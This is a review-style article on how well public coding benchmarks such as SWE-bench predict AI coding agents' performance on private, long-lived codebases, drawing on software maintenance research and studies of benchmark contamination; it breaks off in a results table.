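# Evaluating AI coding agents on changes to existing, idiosyncratic software

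## What changing an existing system involves, and how coding agents are tested on it

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. A person describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, writes the change and usually runs it before handing it back. Companies and researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most of the well-known benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects. But Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that most software engineers work on closed-source code that the models do not know. It is still unclear how well scores on public projects predict performance on such code.

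Suppose a company's billing service adds sales tax to every invoice, and someone in finance asks that registered charities pay none. The new logic may be a single condition that sets the tax to zero for exempt customers. Most of the work is fitting that condition into the existing system. The programmer has to find where the service computes tax, which may be in one place for invoices and another for refunds. The company may already have functions that look up a customer's status and round money the way its accountants want. A new copy of either would work at first but would no longer match once someone changed the original. Other programs also read the invoices. If the monthly accounts export requires a tax line on each one, dropping the line for charities breaks the export, even though every charity now pays the right amount.

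Real requests can be much messier. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies. One of its tasks is to fix invoice billing so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The full instruction is much longer. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some have an outside provider calculate the tax on each invoice from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. An exemption overrides all of these. If the provider rejects an address, the service must report the rejection and still issue the invoice. Once an invoice is settled, the service must file the sale with the provider under that invoice's number. Little of this is difficult to program, but it is specific to one business, and the agent has to work out from the code whatever the request leaves out.

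*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists some constraints that users rarely state, such as reusing existing abstractions and following the conventions of the repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history). Cognition also grades agents on a problem similar to the refund problem above. When a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

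A greenfield task means writing a program from nothing. An existing system, which programmers also call "brownfield", is software already in use, so any change must fit its behaviour and structure. The billing service is an existing system. It is also a bespoke system, because the company had it built for itself, with its own structure, tools and vocabulary. It would also be a legacy system if it were old, still in use, and hard to change because its tests, documentation or authors were missing. A tacit convention is an unwritten rule that a project's programmers follow, such as using the same rounding function for every sum of money.

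These properties are separate, though people often run them together. Half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of public code described below, date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain found some that go back twelve years. Private code can be much younger. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) took its proprietary code from early-stage startups, and a startup may well have built its product exactly as the manual of a popular framework recommends. A bespoke system can have thorough tests, and even a famous open-source project can depend on customs that only its maintainers know. So if an agent does worse on a company's code, the code being private doesn't explain why. The cause might be unfamiliar code, missing tests or unwritten rules, and the company can't tell which from an evaluation that lumps them together.

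Size and organisation also matter. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a large organisation's code is spread over many repositories and several languages, no single identity can access all of it, and the tests are too slow or too partial to run in full on every change. Jarmak says the assumption that results from a public, single-repository benchmark carry over to these conditions needs testing.

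### The parts of a benchmark task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual design in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

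A small example task comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces it as an example of a sound task. The agent is given the text of the issue and the base commit, which is the version of the code just before the human programmers made their change. In SWE-bench, the base commit averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. In this issue, a user reports that `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it reads a variable that has not been set, and includes the few lines that reproduce the crash. The agent does not see the tests or the gold patch, which is the change the human programmers made and serves as the reference solution.

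The agent finds the fault, edits the code and submits a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The benchmark's software applies the patch to the base commit and runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the required change and pass after it. For sympy, the test requires `kernS` to turn that input into the expression `2*x/(x-1)`.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it. They catch damage to things that used to work, and the median SWE-bench task has 51 of them.

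The agent resolves a task if its patch passes every test in both sets, even if the patch looks very different from the gold patch. If any test fails, the agent gets no credit for the task. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the agent resolves.

That rate describes the whole agent, including its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and context. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

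This scheme would work well for the central request in the billing service, because a fail-to-pass test could confirm that a charity's invoice carries no tax. Pass-to-pass tests would protect the accounts export only if somebody had already written a test for it. An agent that wrote its own rounding function would score the same as one that reused the company's, as long as the totals agreed. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) uses "resolved" to mean only that the benchmark accepts the run, not that maintainers would accept the patch or that the tests cover all the relevant behaviour.

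How Jimenez and colleagues gathered their tasks also affects what a score measures. They chose popular projects because these tend to have clear contribution guidelines and better test coverage, and they used only changes that came with tests. Brand and Denain argue that this filter heavily favours small, isolated bugs. It would also yield hardly any tasks from a system with few tests and unwritten rules, so it misses much of what makes the billing service awkward.

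### From single functions to whole repositories

Before SWE-bench, the standard benchmarks tested single functions. HumanEval consists of 164 handwritten problems and MBPP of about 1,000 Python exercises for beginners, most of them with solutions of a few lines. SWE-bench's tasks, which involve whole repositories, were much harder. In the original evaluation, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch from those instead of exploring the code as an agent. SWE-agent, which gave a model tools for moving around the code, raised the figure to about 12.5%.

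Some tasks were nearly impossible as written. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers per task, and dropped any task to which at least one developer raised a serious objection, which removed 68.3%. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these with its best harness, compared with 16% of the original set. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting results. The reasons were flawed tests and contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data.

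OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. Deng and colleagues built it from 1,865 tasks in 41 repositories, 18 of them private, and left out trivial edits. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench. It also gives the agent more help, including a written list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes to create. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation there, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

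No single benchmark has taken over since. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found nine coding benchmarks across the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE, which has newly written tasks set in public repositories, and Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, appear in all three reports. SWE-Bench Pro appears only in the report on Claude. Vibe Code Bench consists of greenfield tasks, in which the agent builds an entire web application from a specification. Of the eight benchmarks they could analyse, Berndt and colleagues found an explicit statement of the ability being measured for only two. They caution that passing tests on a described task does not necessarily show an ability to maintain existing systems.

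### What a score might predict

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the work the test is meant to stand for. A coding benchmark could forecast two different things, level and ranking. Level is the share of real requests an agent will complete. If an agent resolves 80% of the benchmark, it might also succeed on about 80% of the requests for the billing service, or on some other share that can be calculated from its score. Ranking is whether an agent that beats another on the benchmark will also beat it on the billing service.

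Agent *a* has a resolve rate *R*(*a*, *B*) on benchmark *B* and a success rate *R*(*a*, *S*) on system *S*. The level of the score carries over from *B* to *S* if there is a known function *f* such that *R*(*a*, *S*) ≈ *f*(*R*(*a*, *B*)) for every agent *a*. The ranking carries over if, for any two agents *a* and *b*, *R*(*a*, *B*) > *R*(*b*, *B*) generally goes with *R*(*a*, *S*) > *R*(*b*, *S*). If the level carries over and *f* is increasing, the ranking does too. The ranking can carry over without the level, and it's possible that neither does.

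*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), sets out what each step of such an inference requires. Results on a benchmark extend to further tasks of the same kind if the benchmark's tasks are numerous, independent of the model and drawn at random from one population. Contamination breaks the independence condition. But even an uncontaminated SWE-bench would support conclusions only about more issues like those in its 12 Python projects. A company's billing service is outside that population, so conclusions about it need separate evidence that performance holds steady from one kind of code to another.

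There is some reason to expect an agent's success rate on a team's own requests to differ from its benchmark score. Shayanfar and colleagues measured the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three scales: how widely a change spreads through the repository, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the scales, even when their tasks had the same label, such as bug fixing. Agents tended to succeed on concentrated changes to less central code. A team whose requests mostly touch shared, heavily used components should therefore probably expect a lower success rate than the headline figure, even before accounting for anything private or unusual about its code.

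The best-known case of models scoring lower on a new test but keeping their ranking comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, the field's central benchmark, which researchers built by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

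Cognition's figures for eight models on two versions of FrontierCode show a looser form of the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on the harder version 2.0, and Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%. One lost 9 points and the other more than 26, so applying the same discount to every model's score would not have predicted both results. The ranking mostly held, although SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.83 for these eight models. That is fairly high, but both versions come from the same maker, use the same method and rely on open-source projects, so it is only weak evidence that the ranking would hold on a private billing service, which differs from them much more than they differ from each other.

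Models' rankings on a benchmark can also fail to predict their rankings as coding agents. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares the benchmark scores of ten base models (before the training that turns them into assistants and agents) with how the same models later performed as coding agents. The rank correlation was 0.09 for MBPP and −0.39 for HumanEval. With ten models, −0.39 could easily be chance, and the MBPP scores were too close together to separate the models well. Still, choosing among these base models by HumanEval score would not have helped to find the better coding agents.

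A high rank correlation may also partly reflect model size, since large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) controlled for this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study of commonsense reasoning. They ran 23 models on four well-known benchmarks and eight more realistic tasks, and tested whether the benchmark scores helped predict performance on the realistic tasks after accounting for model size and general ability. The scores helped consistently for only a few of the tasks. Repaired versions of the benchmarks, with faulty questions filtered out or rewritten, predicted the realistic tasks no better than the originals. If coding is similar, cleaning up a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, makes its scores a more reliable measure of performance on the benchmark's tasks, but not a better predictor of performance on a company's own work.

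Different users of a score need different forecasts. A company choosing between two agents needs only a ranking. Shayanfar and colleagues began their study in a similar position, because they needed a benchmark for feature work and could not tell which abilities the available ones measured. A company deciding how much work to hand over, and how closely to review it, needs to know the agent's absolute performance. So does an AI developer that uses coding scores to judge risk. OpenAI says that its evaluation results inform deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. In 2024, the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously was a key component of the framework's "Medium" level for model autonomy. At the time, OpenAI worried that impossible tasks in a coding benchmark made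 its models look weaker than they were. By 2026, it had concluded that gains on the same benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen in training.

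## What research on software maintenance says a programmer must know

A benchmark score can predict how well an agent will work on an existing system only if the benchmark tests the skills that such work needs. Research on software maintenance, the work done on a program after its first release, gives some idea of what those skills are. Most of this research predates coding agents, so it studied human programmers.

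### Why software in use keeps changing

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analysed records of more than twenty releases of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. They proposed three laws. A system in use keeps changing until it is cheaper to replace. Its structure deteriorates as people change it, unless someone works specifically to prevent this. Its growth is erratic from one release to the next but follows a regular long-term trend.

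OS/360 rarely grew by more than about 400 modules in one release. Of the three releases that exceeded this, one needed an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two ran late and performed poorly. The system split in two after one of the late releases. But the data were only 21 sets of observations from one system, and Belady and Lehman urged extreme care in interpreting the statistics.

Lehman later restricted the laws to programs that handle some real-world activity, such as billing. Unlike a program that only has to meet a fixed mathematical specification, a billing service can't be finished, because tax rules and customers change. By 1996 there were eight laws, and *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the attempts to test them. Continuing change and continuing growth held up in all the main studies of open-source software,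 but the law of increasing complexity failed in most of them. In Linux, for example, the average complexity of a function fell over time because developers kept adding small functions.

That doesn't quite settle the matter. Belady and Lehman measured complexity as the fraction of modules that a release touched, which is closer to how far a change spreads than to how complicated each function is. The law also makes an exception for systems whose programmers work to keep them simple, so a tidy system does not refute it. Open-source projects may also differ from commercial ones in this respect. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis by Pirzada on several versions of UNIX, which found that growth slowed in the commercial versions, as the laws predict, while the research and academic versions kept growing quickly. A single thesis on one family of systems is thin evidence, but it is a reason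 not to assume that commercial code ages the way open-source code does.

Benchmark designers have started to draw on this work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents make a long series of changes to the same code, cites Lehman's laws as showing that quality inherently degrades during maintenance. The evidence that change never stops is much stronger than the evidence that it always makes code worse.

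Parnas (1994), in *Software Aging*, explained how changes can damage a program. The designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows it can tell which parts a change should touch. Programmers who don't know the concept make changes that violate it, and maintainers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After enough of these changes, even the original designers no longer understand the program. Suppose one function in the billing service is supposed to compute all tax, but a programmer exempts charities in the code that prints invoices. Whoever changes the tax rules next has to know about both places.

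Parnas also pointed out that programs grow because adding new code is easier than modifying code that nobody understands well. An agent that writes its own rounding function is doing the same. A program left unchanged also becomes less satisfactory, because users come to expect more. Parnas wrote from experience and offered no measurements, so the essay is more useful for explaining how these problems arise than for showing how often they do.

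Maintenance is expensive, but the usual figures for its cost are less reliable than they look. Chen and colleagues put it at 60% to 80% of total software costs. In *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (1978), Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins mention rough estimates as high as 75% to 80%. They sent a questionnaire to 120 organisations because so little was known, and 69 replied. The replies confirmed that maintenance and enhancement took up much of the programming groups' resources, but they were based on what managers believed rather than on timing the work.

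The managers attributed 60.3% of maintenance effort to improvements, 18.2% to adapting software to changes around it and 17.4% to fixing faults. In later counts of actual changes to the Linux kernel, the GCC compiler and a commercial product, fixing faults made up more than twice the share the managers gave. A company that wants a realistic mix of tasks in an evaluation would do better to count its own past requests than to use either set of percentages.

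Another survey, *Problems in application software maintenance*, covered 487 organisations and grouped their difficulties into six statistical factors. "User knowledge" accounted for about 60% of the variation the problems shared. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay between the programmers and the system's users, though it doesn't mean that user knowledge caused 60% of the problems. Problems with product quality and programmer effectiveness were greater for older and larger systems.

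### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) tries to explain what a programmer lacks when a change damages a program's design. Its main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One group wrote it, and a second group had to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design documents and the first group's advice, but in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a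 mass of additions had made that structure ineffective.

Naur's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program supports some activity in the world. The activity changes, so modifying the program is part of programming.
2. To modify it well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles things the program already does. A tax exemption for charities might work like the existing exemption for exports, or it might be closer to a discount.
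3. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can write down criteria for recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine.
4. Code and documents therefore cannot hold everything a programmer needs to know. An essential part of it exists only in the minds of the people who work on the program.
5. A program stays in good condition only while people with that knowledge control the changes to it.

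Naur calls this knowledge the "theory" of the program, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the billing service can say which part of the company's business each piece of code corresponds to, explain why the code is the way it is, and work out how a new request should fit in.

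Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and would rather have a new team throw the code away and solve the problem afresh. But he concedes that a completely dead program is probably rare, because new programmers nearly always know something of what the original team knew.

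Naur observes that a programmer can usually produce the same correct behaviour through many different changes to the code. Some extend the program's design naturally and others are just patches added to it, and Naur thinks only someone who has the theory of the program can tell them apart. SWE-bench's hidden tests score all of these changes the same, and they would not penalise the duplicate rounding function either.

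The weakest step in Naur's argument that documents cannot carry the theory seems to be the one from the third premise to the fourth. People learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone giving them criteria, and computers now do too. A repository is full of examples of how its programmers fitted new demands into old code. Its history shows which files changed together and often includes a reason, and its tests record behaviour that somebody once thought worth protecting. A careful reader could learn much of the theory from these, even if nobody could state it as rules.

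The compiler story doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that one group failed to learn enough from the documents, not that every reader would. But it does count partly against the objection. The documents described the facilities that the second group overlooked, and the group still couldn't see that they mattered. Similarly, giving an agent every file in the repository doesn't guarantee that it will use the right one.

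Some knowledge is also never written down. If the company's accountants once asked by telephone for sums to be rounded down, the code shows the rounding and a test may enforce it. A programmer who wants to change the rounding needs to know whether the law requires it or the accountants merely preferred it, and can't learn that from the code or the test. Parnas was more hopeful than Naur about writing such things down. He thought that programmers could document a design precisely in mathematical notation, but that they mostly didn't because documentation does nothing to speed up the next release.

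### How programmers find out what they need

*Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006), a study at Microsoft, gives some evidence on both sides. It draws on interviews with eleven developers and two surveys, each sent to 1,000 people, with answers from 104 and 176 developers analysed. The most common serious problem was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, which 66% of developers agreed they had. Understanding code that someone else had written was a serious problem for 56%, but only 17% had serious trouble with code they had written themselves a while ago. That gap is about what Naur would expect.

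Developers looked for answers in the code first. Of the time they spent trying to understand code, they reported spending 42% reading it, 20% running it in a debugger and 16% looking at earlier versions and the comments attached to changes. So they could recover a lot of what they needed from these sources. When these sources failed, they went to a colleague and seldom used the design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. Almost every team had a "historian", often the person who had been with the code longest.

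Developers almost never wrote down the answers they got. Adding a comment meant going through the full check-in process, and some developers worried that they did not know enough to make a comment permanent, or that having their name on it would make others treat them as the expert. These obstacles suggest that people could record much more of a program's theory than they do, which counts against Naur's strong claim. For an agent that has only the repository, it makes little difference whether the missing explanation was impossible to write down or just too much trouble.

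One developer in the study traced a crash through several layers of code into a part that belonged to someone else. He asked a colleague who was working on that part, tried a fix based on the answer, and asked again when it didn't work. An agent with nobody to ask would have had to guess, or to recognize that it was guessing and say so.

The survey also shows that a change often depends on code elsewhere. Of the developers who responded, 59% said finding all the places where code was duplicated was a serious problem, and 55% said the same about understanding how their own changes affected other code. Developers counted code as duplicated whenever they had to make the same change several times, even if the pieces looked nothing alike. The refund code in the billing service would fit this definition. Fewer than one in five of the people invited answered either survey, and they all worked for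 one company, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

For *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues installed monitoring software on the computers of developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies and analysed 3,244 working hours from 79 people on seven projects. The software classified mouse and keyboard activity using clues such as which window was open and which keys the developer pressed. On average, the developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigating and 5% on editing. They spent nearly half of the comprehension time on web pages rather than code or documents.

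These figures depend on how the software classified behavior such as slowly moving the mouse over code. Its labels almost exactly matched those of developers who reviewed recordings of their own work second by second, but only two developers did this. Earlier studies' estimates for comprehension ranged from 35% to 70%. Despite this uncertainty, typing the change was clearly a small part of the job.

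Xia and colleagues also examined 200 long stretches that developers spent trying to understand code, to identify the causes. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46%, uninformative names to 38% and inconsistent coding styles to 21%. The researchers attributed none to unfamiliarity with the business, yet five of the ten developers they interviewed named it as a cause. Such unfamiliarity may be hard to see in a recording, since a developer who doesn't understand the business looks much like one who doesn't understand the code.

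Developers with less than three years of professional experience spent 66% of their time on comprehension, compared with 44% for those with more than five. One senior developer, who had worked on more than 20 projects, most of them similar, could often guess from a requirements document how the code would look, but expected to lose that advantage on an unfamiliar kind of project. General experience seems to help most when a system resembles others, so it may help less with a bespoke system.

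Even good programmers need time to adjust when they join a team. At Microsoft, newcomers often had a mentor, in many cases the team's historian. Their first tasks were low-risk bugs chosen to introduce them to the code, and colleagues reviewed their early changes with extra care. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Zhou and Mockus measured how long this adjustment takes. The number of tasks a developer completed each month levelled off within a few months on small and medium projects, but took up to a year on a large one. When they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they studied. In a benchmark like SWE-bench, the agent starts every task as a newcomer and has no mentor. Researchers have since timed outsiders and maintainers on the same tasks, which measures the effect of familiarity more directly.

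### Local habits in code

Some of what a newcomer has to learn can be measured as statistics. In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues used a simple language model that predicts each token of code (a name, symbol or keyword) from the few tokens before it. They scored it by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*(*tᵢ* | the preceding tokens)

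Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to *tᵢ*, the token that actually came next. A score of 3 bits means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking from eight equally likely ones. Code was considerably more predictable than English. A model trained on one project also predicted other files from that project better than files from elsewhere, so part of the regularity came from the project rather than the programming language.

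Tu, Su and Devanbu followed this up in *On the Localness of Software* (2014). They added a cache, which stores recent patterns from the surrounding code, and combined its predictions with those of the general model. This improved the predictions, because within a small area of code programmers reuse names and phrases that are rare elsewhere.

A tacit convention can therefore leave a visible pattern in the code. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014), Allamanis, Barr and colleagues describe a tool that learns a project's naming and formatting habits and suggests changes where code departs from them. They submitted 18 patches based on its suggestions to five open-source projects, and the maintainers accepted 14. This is decent evidence that the tool had detected patterns the maintainers cared about.

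Frequency is an imperfect guide to what a team wants, however. If the billing team is halfway through replacing an old tax function, most of the code still calls the old one, and an agent that copies the most common pattern will give the team more code to replace. The statistics also cover names and layout much better than the reasons for a system's structure. Evaluators need separate tests of whether agents find and follow conventions.

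Older evidence suggests that what a model learns on one project may be of little use on another. In *Cross-project Defect Prediction* (2009), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues trained statistical models to predict which parts of a program would have defects, then tested them on different programs. Only 3.4% of 622 such predictions among 12 applications met their standard for success. A model trained on the Firefox browser worked on Internet Explorer, but one trained on Internet Explorer did not work on Firefox. Those models were far simpler than a coding agent and did a different job, so the 3.4% is not an estimate of how often an agent's skills will transfer. The study does show that results from one system may not hold for another, even when the two seem similar.

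### What a test of maintenance should exercise

On this evidence, a test of maintenance skill should require an agent to do the following:

- Find every place that a change has to reach, including code that does the same job but looks different. A request about tax on invoices should cost the agent marks if it leaves refunds wrong.
- Use what the system already provides. Because a patch that bypasses existing functions can behave identically, somebody has to examine the code as well as run it.
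- Work out why code is the way it is from its history, its tests and documents that may be out of date. Some tasks should include a document that contradicts the code.
- Recognise when the repository does not contain the answer. The right response may be to ask, so the test needs someone or something that can reply.
- Follow local patterns, including those that differ from common practice elsewhere and those that the team has only begun to adopt.
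- Protect behaviour that other programs rely on, whether or not the project's own tests cover it.
- Make improvements and adapt to outside changes as well as fix bugs, in proportions taken from the organisation's own records.
- Leave the code in a state that makes the next change no harder, which only a sequence of changes can reveal.
- Get better with familiarity. Comparing an agent's first tasks on a system with later ones, after it has had access to notes or a knowledgeable colleague, would show how much of its difficulty comes from being new.

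## How familiarity with public code raises scores

The model inside a coding agent may have been trained on the code in a public benchmark. Training data contains large amounts of public text, including popular open-source projects and their documentation, release notes and years of discussion. It doesn't contain a company's private billing service, so part of a public score may come from familiarity that the agent won't have with private code.

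That knowledge is of three kinds:

- The model has seen the solution. It may reproduce the gold patch, or just remember which file the patch changed. On the billing service this is worth nothing, because the change that finance wants doesn't exist yet.
- The model knows the repository. Even for a change it has never seen, it knows roughly where things are, what their names are and how the project prefers to do them. This doesn't carry over to the billing service either, except for any open-source code that the company has copied into it.
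- The model knows the common idioms of a framework. If the company built its service on Django, a popular toolkit for web applications in Python, the model already knows how Django programs usually define a database table or check a form. This does survive on private code, as long as the company uses the framework in the usual way. A company with a home-made framework gets much less from it.

Django is also one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, so on its tasks a model's knowledge of the framework is hard to distinguish from its knowledge of the repository. Public discussion on sites such as the programming forum Stack Overflow adds to both, but nobody has discussed the billing service there. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), a test of models on questions about public repositories, found that some of the models' answers matched accepted Stack Overflow answers almost word for word.

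### What models remember

In February 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to measure how much of SWE-bench Verified they had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to question the model being tested, adapting its approach as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5's questions had given the solution away.

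All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the text-matching pattern central to the fix, with the right line numbers. Claude named the file and the method and quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. OpenAI published examples rather than a count. A model that can recite a fix when prompted may not use it when working as an agent.

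There is one clear case of a model using such knowledge on a task. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model seems to have drawn on Django's release notes rather than the gold patch, so it benefited from knowledge of the repository. If all 31 successes depended on knowledge like this, they would account for about six percentage points of a score on 500 tasks.

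Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar probe with human judges. They revealed each issue to a model a piece at a time and looked for correct details they had not yet shown it. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have inferred from familiarity with the project.

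Models also differ in how much of the original code they reproduce, so familiarity could affect their rankings as well as their scores. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild 186 public programs from specifications, then measured how much of the new code consisted of 12-token sequences that also appear in the original. The share exceeded half on 30 programs for Claude Fable 5 and never exceeded 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that copying raised Claude's score, but anyone comparing the two models on public code would have to rule that out.

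### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the repository, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59% of newer issues from the same projects and 55% of issues from seven other popular projects.

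The drop from 76% to 59% suggests that the models remembered particular tasks. Clearer task descriptions may explain some of it, since OpenAI had chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. But o3 got 69% on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set, so clarity probably explains less than half of the drop. In a second experiment that also suggests memorization, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the real code on Verified tasks, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

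Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards the 12 SWE-bench repositories, but their results give little support for this. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was about 50% both on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects and on issues from other projects. Those other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are as famous as any in SWE-bench, so the comparison can't measure how much familiarity with a repository raises accuracy.

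The 50% is more informative, because someone new to a private repository could hardly name the exact path of the right file half the time without looking at the code. About a quarter of the issues contain a file path or something like it, but without those issues, o3 still got 47% on the outside projects.

### Scores on secret and fresh tasks

If familiarity raises scores, agents should do worse on tasks their models haven't seen. For *SWE-bench-secret*, Kio (2024) collected 457 tasks from three popular GitHub repositories and kept the tasks and project names secret. Kio ran two agents using GPT-4o on 58 of the tasks. SWE-agent solved one (1.7%), compared with 18.3% on public benchmark tasks. AutoCodeRover solved two (3.4%), compared with 19.0% on public tasks.

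The details behind these gaps don't fit contamination, even though the gaps look like strong evidence of it. Every solved task dated from 2024, after most models' training data ended. The agents solved none of the older tasks, which GPT-4o was more likely to have seen. The tasks' dates may not explain this, because 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 came from one project, which supplied none of the older ones. The other two projects may have been harder.

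Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built software that keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub. Their leaderboard marks any result for which an issue is older than the model. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 11.3% to 9.3%. However, experienced developers had screened the Verified tasks, while software collected and checked the new ones. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores.

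Comparing older and newer tasks within SWE-rebench avoids that problem. SWE-rebench reports results for 13 model configurations on tasks from January 2025 and on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. This is weak evidence either way, because the January tasks were probably too recent for most of the models to have trained on.

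Those models are long out of date, but the gap between familiar and fresh tasks remains. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model, and it resolved 17.3% of them. With the same harness, it resolved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified.

### Disguising a familiar repository

A cleaner test keeps the tasks and changes how the code looks. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) imitated private libraries by renaming pandas and NumPy as "Monkey" and "BeatNum". Chen and colleagues disguise whole repositories with a tool called SchrodingerRepo. It rewords the issue, renames the project's own files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders the definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the fault without changing its behavior. The tool translates the agent's commands back into the original names, so everything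 still runs. It leaves names from outside libraries unchanged, so the agent can still use what it knows about them, as it could on private code.

Resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified fell for all four models:

| Model | Original code | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
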